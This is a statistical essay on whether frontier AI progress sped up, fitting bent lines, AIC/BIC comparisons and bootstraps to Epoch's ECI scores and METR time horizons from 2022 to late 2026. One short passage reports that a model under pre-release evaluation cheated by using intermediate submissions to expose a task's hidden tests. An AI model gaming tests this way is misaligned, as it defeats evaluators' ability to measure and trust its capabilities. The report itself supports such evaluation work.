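ECI scores also contain error, so the highest of several tends to be one whose error was positive. Among equally able models, the higher of two scores is on average 0.6 standard deviations too high, and the highest of ten is 1.5 too high. Epoch's data include more than 50 models from 2025 and under a dozen from 2022, so this bias has probably grown over the period. Epoch reports that its broad conclusions hold for all four ways of preparing the data.

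### One line, then two

The single line is y = a + bt, where y is the ECI score and t is the date in years. Least squares picks the a and b that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared distances between the scores and the line. Fitted to the 17 scores, the line rises 10.9 ECI points a year and has an RSS of 237. Four models in a row lie above the line, then five below it, and nearly all the later ones above it again. If the errors were random, the models above and below the line would usually be more mixed.

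A line with one bend has the formula

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ)

where τ is the date of the break. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ the slope is b + c. The two lines meet at τ by construction. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, describes the simplest way of fitting it: for any fixed τ this is an ordinary regression, so a computer can try many dates and keep the one with the lowest RSS. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates. The best was 8 April 2024, with 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a speed-up of 1.85 times. The RSS falls to 138.

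The same calculation with other break dates shows how much worse they fit.

| Break date | RSS | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 14 March 2023 (GPT-4) | 216 | 7.7 | 12.4 |
| 1 September 2023 | 176 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 29 February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | 141 | 8.1 | 15.2 |
| 8 April 2024 (best) | 138 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | 159 | 9.1 | 16.8 |
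| 17 December 2024 (o1) | 181 | 9.6 | 17.8 |

With the strict series of 15 released models, the best break stays at around April 2024, and the slope is 7.8 before it and 15.6 after. The result therefore doesn't depend on including the unreleased models.

The average of 8.3 points a year doesn't match the actual pace in any period. The frontier rose 22 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4 and 0.8 points in the year after it. A line with only one bend can't show a steep rise followed by a flat year. Three early models, Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, account for three quarters of the remaining residual sum of squares.

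### Is the bend worth two more parameters?

Two joined lines can never fit worse than one, because setting c to zero turns them back into one. The fall in RSS has to be larger than useless parameters would have achieved by fitting noise. Two standard scores make the comparison, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

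Here n is the number of points, k is the number of fitted parameters, and a lower value is better. The first term is the same in both formulas and measures how badly the line fits the data. If the errors follow a bell curve, this term equals, up to a constant, minus twice the log of the probability that the fitted line gives to the data.

AIC estimates how badly the model would fit fresh data. A useless parameter lowers the misfit term by about 1 on the data in hand, because it fits some of the noise, and raises it by about 1 on fresh data, where the noise is different. Adding 2 per parameter corrects for both. BIC approximates how probable the data are, averaged over all the values the parameters might have taken. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible outcomes, so it assigns less to the one that occurred. The resulting penalty is ln n per parameter, or 2.83 for 17 points.

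The single line has k = 2 and a misfit term of 17 × ln(237/17) = 44.8, which gives an AIC of 48.8 and a BIC of 50.4. The joined lines have k = 4, because Epoch AI counts a, b, c and τ. Their misfit term is 35.6, which gives an AIC of 43.6 and a BIC of 47.0. Both values are lower than the single line's, so the joined lines are the better model on both criteria.

Taking the exponential of half a gap converts it into odds. The AIC gap gives a ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend, and the BIC gap gives a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data should multiply the prior odds of a bend by 5.7. This is moderate evidence, and it depends on treating τ as an ordinary parameter, even though searching thousands of dates for τ gives more chances to fit noise than adding one more slope would.

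Health researchers fit the same bent lines to disease and workforce trends, and some use stricter criteria for adding a break. *The workforce trends of physician assistants in Iowa (1995-2015)* uses a variant of BIC called BIC3, which counts three parameters for each break instead of two. On Epoch's 17 points, BIC3 is 50.4 for one line and 49.8 for two, which reduces the Bayes factor to 1.4, hardly any evidence for a break. *Mortality From Chronic Chagas Cardiomyopathy in Brazil* compared BIC with a stricter permutation test, which reshuffles the errors thousands of times to see how large a bend chance can produce. In two of eight series, BIC kept a break that the permutation test did not.

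### How well the data fix the date

A bootstrap estimates how different the answer might have been if a slightly different set of models had come out. Epoch drew models from its data at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it had a set of the original size. In such a set, some models appear more than once and about 37 per cent don't appear at all. Epoch then rebuilt the frontier, searched again for the best break, and repeated the process many times. The interval covers the middle 90 per cent of the results.

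| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The intervals for the two slopes don't overlap, so it seems fairly safe to say that progress sped up by some amount. The date of the change is much less certain, with a 17-month interval that runs from three days after the release of GPT-4 to 24 days before the release of o1-preview. The fit is far too imprecise to identify April 2024 as the moment when progress changed pace.

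The intervals are wide partly because single models affect the result so much. More than a third of the resamples lack the first GPT-4. In most of those, the best model of 2023 is the June version of GPT-4, at 121.9, so the frontier rises gradually through 2023 instead of staying flat as it does in the full data. That probably moves the estimated break earlier. The bootstrap also treats each score as exact. Drawing new errors for the scores as well would make the intervals wider still.

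The interval ends 24 days before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The method is too rough for so small a margin to rule out reasoning models as the start of the faster trend. Another standard interval keeps every date at which the misfit term is within 2.7 of its minimum. On the same 17 points, it runs from about November 2023 to the beginning of October 2024, which includes the release of o1-preview.

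Requiring the lines to meet can also shift the estimated date of the break. Suppose the frontier jumped by four points in September 2024 and also began to climb faster. Epoch AI's September 2026 slopes are 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, so the later line gains 8 points a year on the earlier one. Extended backwards, it meets the earlier line in March 2024, half a year before the jump. A joined fit would therefore tend to put the break some months too early.

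Allowing a jump removes this bias but makes the break date harder to estimate. *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models* (Hidalgo, Lee and Seo, 2017) shows that when the analyst allows for a jump but the true change is a bend, the error in the estimated date shrinks only with the cube root of the number of points. Halving the error would therefore take eight times as much data, or 136 points instead of the 17 available.

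### Eight curves, judged by prediction

A bend is not the only alternative to a straight line. The frontier might have been speeding up smoothly all along, in which case any break date is an artefact of the formula. Epoch AI took this up in April 2026 with eight candidates:

| Curve | Formula | What the slope does |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | stays constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | differs by type of model, as does the level |
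| Piecewise | one line or two joined lines, whichever has the lower BIC | changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | grows slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | grows by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | grows at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

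For METR's time horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so the single line already represents exponential growth in hours. Epoch constrained the last five curves so that they could not slow down. The comparison can therefore distinguish steady progress from accelerating progress, but none of the curves represents a smooth slowdown.

Epoch scored the curves by expanding-window prediction. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, compared the curve's predictions with the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. It measured the error in each window as the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Epoch computed this error for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided in advance to judge the curves by the six-month error.

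For example, in the December 2025 scores, a straight line through the nine frontier points up to May 2024 rises 8.3 points a year. It predicts 132.9 for o1-mini, which scored 136.4, and 135.0 for o1, which scored 142.3. Only o1-mini falls within six months of the end of the window, so the six-month error is 3.6 points. Four models fall within a year, and the 12-month error is 6.8 points. A curve that bends upwards would have missed by less here, but it would have predicted scores that were too high if the frontier had kept rising at its old rate.

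Comparing the curves' out-of-sample predictions guards against overfitting better than AIC or BIC does, since a parameter that only fits noise makes the predictions worse. The test is also hard for a real break to pass. *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting* (Boot and Pick, 2017) shows that a forecaster should ignore small breaks even when they are real, because estimating the extra slope adds more error than it removes. So if an accelerating curve predicts best, that is better evidence of acceleration than a lower RSS.

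The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons and Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks. A single line predicted best on the fourth. In the split, reasoning models start from a higher level and improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

To test how robust these rankings were, Epoch dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data, and ranked the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of these reruns as a near-tie. Several smoothly accelerating curves met this threshold on each of the three measures. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against a constant pace since 2023 than for a break, because a switch to a new steady rate and a continuously rising rate look nearly alike so far.

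The split also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Epoch chose the two categories already knowing that reasoning models had done well, and the ECI scores come from a fit to all the data, including results that no forecaster in 2024 could have seen. The split's advantage must come from the later windows, because the first ECI window closes in June 2024, when no reasoning model existed.

### The same test on METR's horizons

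Epoch AI searched METR's time horizons for a single break and found a 40 per cent speed-up in October 2024. An independent analyst refitted METR's data and got an earlier date, posting the results on an online forum. The analyst fitted the logarithm of the horizon for state-of-the-art models only, found that two joined lines had a lower BIC than one, and placed the start of the faster trend around February or March 2024.

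Commenters were sceptical. One, who had worked on this kind of regression for years, said the break date was not robust and predicted that it would vary by several months. The analyst was already running a few thousand trials, each with a random fifth of the points removed, to see how often the break survived, and now recorded the break dates as well. The median was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024. The middle 90 per cent ran from the start of January 2023 to mid-May 2024.

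The dates clustered more tightly than the analyst expected, but removing a fifth of the points changes the data only slightly. Statisticians double the resulting spread for well-behaved estimates, and a break date is not especially well behaved. Even without the doubling, the 90 per cent range is 16 months long and extends mostly to earlier dates, much like Epoch's range for the ECI. It excludes October 2024, Epoch's own date for the break in METR's data.

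Another commenter objected that an extra parameter can always remove the error on the last point. The analyst answered that BIC penalises extra parameters for this reason. The commenter found BIC arbitrary too, and proposed starting from honest prior odds, say four to one in favour of a single line, and updating them with the data. With those odds, the ECI's Bayes factor of 5.7 gives a 59 per cent probability of a bend, and the 1.4 from BIC3 gives 26 per cent. Even prior odds would give 85 and 58 per cent. A good part of the disagreement over whether the ECI has a break in 2024 may come from different prior odds.

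### How these tests go wrong

Breaks near the end of a series attract the most attention but are the least reliable. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points after two months, a rate of 2 points a year. Six weeks later Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 Pro by 3.7 points, a rate of 32 points a year. A reader could have inferred a plateau in October 2025 and a sharp acceleration in late November. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen 2012) recommends searching only the middle 70 per cent of a series. Epoch searched between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, which leaves as few as two models on one side. The same caution applies to the breaks proposed for late 2025.

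Short series produce breaks by chance. Ho and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data in which ability rose at a constant rate. The method fits one break and reports an acceleration when the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set factor. It wrongly reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, a reported acceleration multiplies the odds of a real one by at most 2.6, even if the method detects every real acceleration. On the actual scores, the method put the break in April 2024 and the later slope at 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the threshold of 2 they had set.

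As a rule of thumb, *Trends and impact of government prevention policies on pulmonary tuberculosis notification* allows one break in a series of 7 to 11 observations, two for 12 to 16, and three for 17 or more. Epoch's series has 17 models, just enough for three breaks, but the rule suits yearly counts better than unevenly spaced model releases. Four of the 17 models came out within 14 weeks of one another, and they provide little information about the slope over the following two years.

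Frontier points also depend on one another, although the usual formulas assume they are independent. Each record has to exceed the one before, and some records come from closely related models, such as o3 and o3-pro or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which share strengths and weaknesses. The 17 points therefore contain less information than 17 independent measurements would, so the AIC and BIC gaps overstate the evidence for a bend.

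Mixing ECI editions can create a false change of slope, particularly where the frontier is flat. In the December 2025 edition, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and Claude 3 Opus 126.6, a gain of 0.8 points over the year between them. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4's ability converts to 125.0. Combining that figure with the later edition's score for Claude 3 Opus doubles the apparent gain to 1.6 points.

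The most common error is to choose the break after looking at the data and then test it as if it had been chosen beforehand. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured the effect of this error on economists' claim that the trend of American output had broken, perhaps with the oil shock of the early 1970s. The highest value of a standard test statistic for a break was 6.1, above the textbook 5 per cent significance threshold of 3.1. Christiano simulated 1,000 series with no break and took the highest statistic from each. The correct threshold was 10.2, and a little over 40 per cent of the simulated series exceeded 6.1.

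For bent lines, Muggeo puts the true rate of false positives at three to five times the nominal one, and recommends a correction by the statistician Robert Davies. It takes the test statistic for c at several candidate dates and computes

p ≈ Φ(−M) + V · e^(−M²/2) / √(8π)

where M is the largest of the statistics, V is the total distance that they travel up and down from one date to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One doubles the result if the slope could have changed in either direction. In Epoch's series the statistic climbs from −0.8 for a break in early 2022 to 3.2 for one in April 2024 and falls back to 0.9 by August 2025, so V is about 6.2. A test that ignores the search gives a p-value of 0.7 per cent. Davies's formula gives about 2 per cent, or about 6 after an allowance for having only 17 points. The bend of 2024 is thus close to the usual borderline of significance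 on the ECI alone, before any correction for dependence.

A more thorough method is to simulate the whole search, as Christiano did. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose research experiments, tests its own trend this way. It scans every release date that leaves at least three models on each side, then repeats the scan on 3,000 artificial series built from the errors of a single fitted line. It also chooses the break date again in each bootstrap draw, which widened its interval for one doubling time from 2.3 to 4.8 months with the date fixed to 1.7 to 5.0 months.

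If the date of the bend is chosen independently of the data, it doesn't have to be fitted, so the model has one fewer parameter. For a bend set in advance at the release of o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, k would be 3 and the BIC 46.5, slightly better than the 47.0 for April, the best date Epoch's search found. Hardly anyone chose the September date in advance, but an analyst with an independent reason to expect a break then would find nothing in these 17 points to prefer April.

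## What the series shows, 2022 to 2026

Two joined lines average over the strangest year in the data, the one in which the frontier hardly moved. To see that year one has to go through the scores model by model. These are the models that set a record in Epoch AI's ECI edition of 1 September 2026:

| Date | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | |
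| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 352 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 40 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 34 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed | 38 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 84 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 96 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 104 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 16 |
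| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 55 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed | 58 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 61 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 42 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 23 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 56 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 28 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 49 |
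| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 47 |

This edition leaves out models from before 2023, so the rise to GPT-4 has to come from the extended edition of December 2025.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In Epoch AI's extended edition, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 (interval 104.3 to 122.2) and GPT-4 scores 125.8 (interval 114.6 to 132.7), a gain of 7.2 points. The intervals overlap by 7.6 points, so these two scores alone leave some doubt about whether GPT-4 was better.

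Other scores show that GPT-4 was clearly the stronger model. The September 2026 edition has three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model in the GPT-3.5 family, and they score between 113.0 and 118.2, which is 8 to 13 points below GPT-4. The bottom of GPT-4's interval in that edition, 120.8, is above the top of the interval for the June 2023 version of Turbo, 117.6. The size of the improvement is less certain and could be 7 points or nearly twice that.

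The rate is even less certain because it depends on the starting date. The 7-point gain took a year if we count from March 2022, Epoch's date for GPT-3.5, but only 15 weeks if we count from the release of ChatGPT, which is a rate of 25 points a year. People who remember GPT-4 as a sudden leap are probably counting from ChatGPT.

### The flat year

For the next 50 weeks, no model beat GPT-4. Epoch lists more than 50 models released between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the best of them, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 126.0. Claude 3 Opus then beat GPT-4's score by 0.3 points.

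Scores plateaued in 2023 only at the very top. Weaker models improved a good deal, and most developers spent the year catching up. LLaMA-65B, Meta's best downloadable model in February 2023, scores 109.7. By December the French company Mistral had released a downloadable model, Mixtral 8x7B, that scores 118.0, halving the gap to GPT-4. Anthropic went from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

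The size of the gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus is uncertain. If the errors in their scores are independent, the 90 per cent range for the true gain runs from about −5 to +6 points. The apparent plateau also depends heavily on the first GPT-4's score. When gains are measured from the weaker June 2023 version instead, the frontier rises 4.6 points by February 2024 and the plateau mostly disappears.

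The time horizon gives some independent support for a plateau. On METR's January 2026 suite, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon, and GPT-4o's is only slightly longer. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon grew by half a doubling in 14 months. At the average pace since the start of 2024, it would have doubled nearly five times. METR's older suite shows a larger gain between the two versions of GPT-4, but still only about two thirds of a doubling in eight months.

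### The rise of 2024 and the step at o1

After Claude 3 Opus, a new model set the record every five or six weeks. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together added 3.5 points in 16 weeks, a rate of 11 points a year, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model.

The December 2025 edition makes this stretch look steeper because it gives Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points and dates it 24 May 2024. In the newer edition, Epoch lists the May version at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7. On the newer scores, the frontier passed 132 in September, with o1-mini. A bent line fitted to these scores would probably put the break somewhat later than 8 April.

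OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The higher-scoring of the two, o1-mini, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points, and o1 added 6.0 in December. Since GPT-4, no other model has raised the frontier by more than 3.2 points. The frontier gained 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. At its later pace, that gain would have taken nearly eleven months.

### Two years inside one line

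For its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to the ten record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year, and the non-reasoning line rises 6. The reasoning line fits its models closely, with none more than 2.2 points away from it.

The non-reasoning line fits much less well. It runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, almost exactly two years, and those two years were nothing like each other:

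| Period | From | To | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.5 | 0.3 |
| 29 February 2024 to 27 February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.5 | GPT-4.5, 137.6 | 11.1 |

The overall rate of 6 points a year averages a period of almost no improvement, between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with a later period of about 11 points a year. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above the overall trend line, Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 below it, and GPT-4.5 is 2.1 above it. The models between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5 rise steadily from below the line to above it. A separate line fitted to the nine records from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises 10.8 points a year and is within 0.9 points of every record.

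Anyone who quotes Epoch's two rates to say that reasoning models improve more than twice as fast is comparing a line that starts in September 2024 with one that includes the flat year. Since early 2024 the rates are closer, at 14 and 11. The steeper line's starting point was chosen in hindsight and is low. But the intervals for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5 are six points apart at their nearest ends, so the second year's rise can't be noise.

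The lines also differ in level. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already nearly 5 points above the other.

### From o1 to Claude Fable 5

From o1 to Claude Fable 5, the frontier rose 19.8 points in just under 18 months, or 13 a year. It rose about 9 points a year until GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then about 18 a year until June 2026. These two rates are not enough to establish a second speed-up, because the periods were chosen after seeing the data.

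METR's time horizons cover most of the same period. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 release, and the later ones are METR's values as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Released | Model | ECI | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 126.0 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
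| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | about 5 min | 3–10 min |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 101 min | 58–170 min |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 320 min | 170–729 min |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | about 5.9 h | |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |
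| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | not listed | at least 16 h | |

The horizon grew twelvefold in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and twelvefold again in the just over eleven months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The pace on this scale therefore changed most somewhere between the flat stretch that ends with GPT-4o and the arrival of the first reasoning models, much as it did on the ECI.

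The later rows need some care because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026 that had affected its measurements. Metavert's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 4.9 hours, compared with the 5.3 hours METR had published in January. The 8 per cent difference is tiny compared with the intervals, but it is another reason not to read much into any single step.

The two scales agree fairly well on how far models have come. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose 23.8 points. METR's old task suite shows 4.7 doublings over the same span, or 5.1 points per doubling, while the new suite shows 5.9, or 4.0 points per doubling. The ratio changed because METR changed its tasks, so any conversion from ECI points to hours needs to specify the suite.

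The two measures agree less closely for individual models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost the same ECI, but Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is one and a half times as long. METR's tasks mostly involve software, while the ECI also covers many other areas.

Put together, the record looks like this:

| Period | Frontier | ECI | Points a year | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise to GPT-4, Mar 2022 – Mar 2023 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 118.6 to 125.8 (Dec 2025 edition) | 7, or 25 from ChatGPT's release | not measured on the new suite |
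| Plateau, Mar 2023 – Feb 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 126.2 to 126.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 to 3.6 min (by Nov 2023) |
| Renewed rise, Feb – Jun 2024 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 126.5 to 130.0 | 11 | about 5 min (GPT-4o) |
| Step, Jun – Dec 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | 130.0 to 142.7 | 26 | 5 to 60 min (May 2024 to Feb 2025) |
| Fast climb, Dec 2024 – Jun 2026 | o1 to Claude Fable 5 | 142.7 to 162.5 | 13 | 1 to 12 h (Feb 2025 to Feb 2026) |

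Two releases account for the whole step, so it is better treated as a jump in level than as a separate period with its own rate of improvement. The renewed rise lasted only 16 weeks at the frontier, though non-reasoning models kept improving at the same rate for another eight months.

### What people said at the time

Progress did plateau in 2023, but the best-known claims of a plateau came later. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

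This was about a year out of date as a description of the frontier. By mid-November the record was 136.6, ten points higher than in February. Without reasoning models it would have been 134.3, still a gain of nearly eight points. The narrower claim that extra pretraining was producing smaller gains than before might still be right. Scores listed by date can't test it, because they don't show how much compute each model used.

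OpenAI released that model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many reviewers were understandably disappointed. It scored 137.6, five points behind o1, which was already ten weeks old, and four behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out three days before. But it was also the best non-reasoning model yet released, and slightly above the trend for such models. Within seven weeks Gemini 2.5 Pro and then o3 had raised the record to 147.1, so it was a mistake to take GPT-4.5 as a sign that the whole field had stalled.

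When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, some of the sceptics made checkable claims. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes on the test suite used at the time. The post concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

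tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted the same result on the same forum, alongside 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 for o3. One reply compared GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon, 25 minutes, with the curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, which had about four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year. Another pointed out that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench was 75 per cent, when the scenario needed 85 by the end of the month.

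Their doubts about the fastest forecasts were justified. The 50 per cent horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released before the end of 2025, were less than twice GPT-5's. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the eight-hour horizon in February 2026, though on a different task suite and with a very wide confidence interval.

The series shows no plateau. GPT-5 scored 150.0, almost exactly matching the reasoning trend's value of 150.1 on its release date, and the frontier rose another 12.5 points in the next ten months. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was more than three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the older edition. But nine other models had set records between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a user switching from o3-pro to GPT-5 saw a gain of only 2.5 points.

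### The pause of mid-2026

Claude Fable 5 took the record on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5. When Epoch collected its data on 1 September, 84 days later, it had scores for 20 newer models, and none had beaten that record. Claude Opus 5 came closest with 161.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1. At that point, it was reasonable to ask whether a second plateau had begun.

A gap of 84 days between records would not be unusual. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, the average wait for a new record was 53 days, and two of the 12 waits were longer than 84 days. If records arrive at random at that average rate, about 20 per cent of waits would last at least 84 days.

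A second test is whether the record falls within Epoch's prediction interval, the range that should contain the score of the next record-setting model nine times out of ten, given its release date. Epoch built the interval by refitting the trend to 500 resampled sets of ECI scores and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. On 1 September the trend stood at 165.2 and the lower limit at 161.9, so the record of 162.5 was below trend but inside the range. The lower limit would not pass the record until 17 September.

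A pause that lasts beyond that date would not reliably indicate a plateau, because the same test, applied retrospectively to this trend, gives two false alarms. The lower limit passed o1-mini's score around 25 November 2024, in the same month as the reports of stalled scaling, but o1 scored six points higher three weeks later. The limit passed GPT-5 Pro's score around 20 October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro set a new record four weeks after that.

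The reason is that Epoch's range describes a model released that day, whereas on an average day between September 2024 and June 2026 the record-holder had already been out for about 32 days, in which time the trend rises 1.3 points. A fair rule for a standing record would therefore have to wait longer than the lower limit alone would require.

The pause also partly reflects which models Epoch listed. Pro versions set three of OpenAI's previous records, scoring 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points above the ordinary GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but Epoch's list had no Pro version of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.4 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5 after 11 weeks, a rate of 11 points a year. A Pro version with the usual advantage would have scored about 163 or 164 and ended the pause in July. Anthropic's Opus models also kept improving, gaining 3.9 points between Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Claude Opus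 5 in July.

However, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all lie within 1.5 points of one another, and their intervals are about six points wide. Claude Fable 5 may therefore not have been better than GPT-5.5 Pro, in which case the standstill had lasted since 23 April, over four months. This is the reading that most favours a plateau, and the data available by 1 September couldn't exclude it.

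METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon before release, but the result depended too heavily on how METR treated cheating to be useful. For example, the model had used its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

### September to December 2026

GPT-6 Astra ended the pause in September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts it at 166 on the ECI, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's trend for the first half of September runs from 165.2 to 165.7. After a summer without records, the frontier was back about where the earlier trend would have put it, as one would expect if the pause was noise. The gain was uneven. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but it scored 164 on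 software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

By the end of the month Google had caught up or nearly caught up. It had at first given its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to selected users. On the ECI, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Argon at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which shared the lead. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon and GPT-6 Astra both score 53 on a different composite index, on which Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scores 30.

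Claude Fable 5.1 had thus gone from 164 to 166 within weeks without any change to the model. GPT-6 Astra moved further, from 166 to 169 by November. Epoch had meanwhile switched to a new statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents it as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so most of Astra's shift probably came from new test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Those tests are now saturated, so Astra's place on the scale depends on whichever harder tests come next.

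This matters for the newest record, set by Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model came out on 9 November with a score of 174, above what the pre-Astra trend would have predicted. The September edition's line gives a prediction of 167.9 for that day and an upper limit of 173.9, so the score, taken at face value, is just outside the range. But if the later edition places the newest models about 3 points higher, as it does Astra, the comparable score is about 171, which is above the prediction but well inside the range.

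In the November edition, the score rose 5 points in about two months, from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2. That is larger than any single gain between o1 and Claude Fable 5, but smaller than either of the two gains that made up the 2024 step. Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point.

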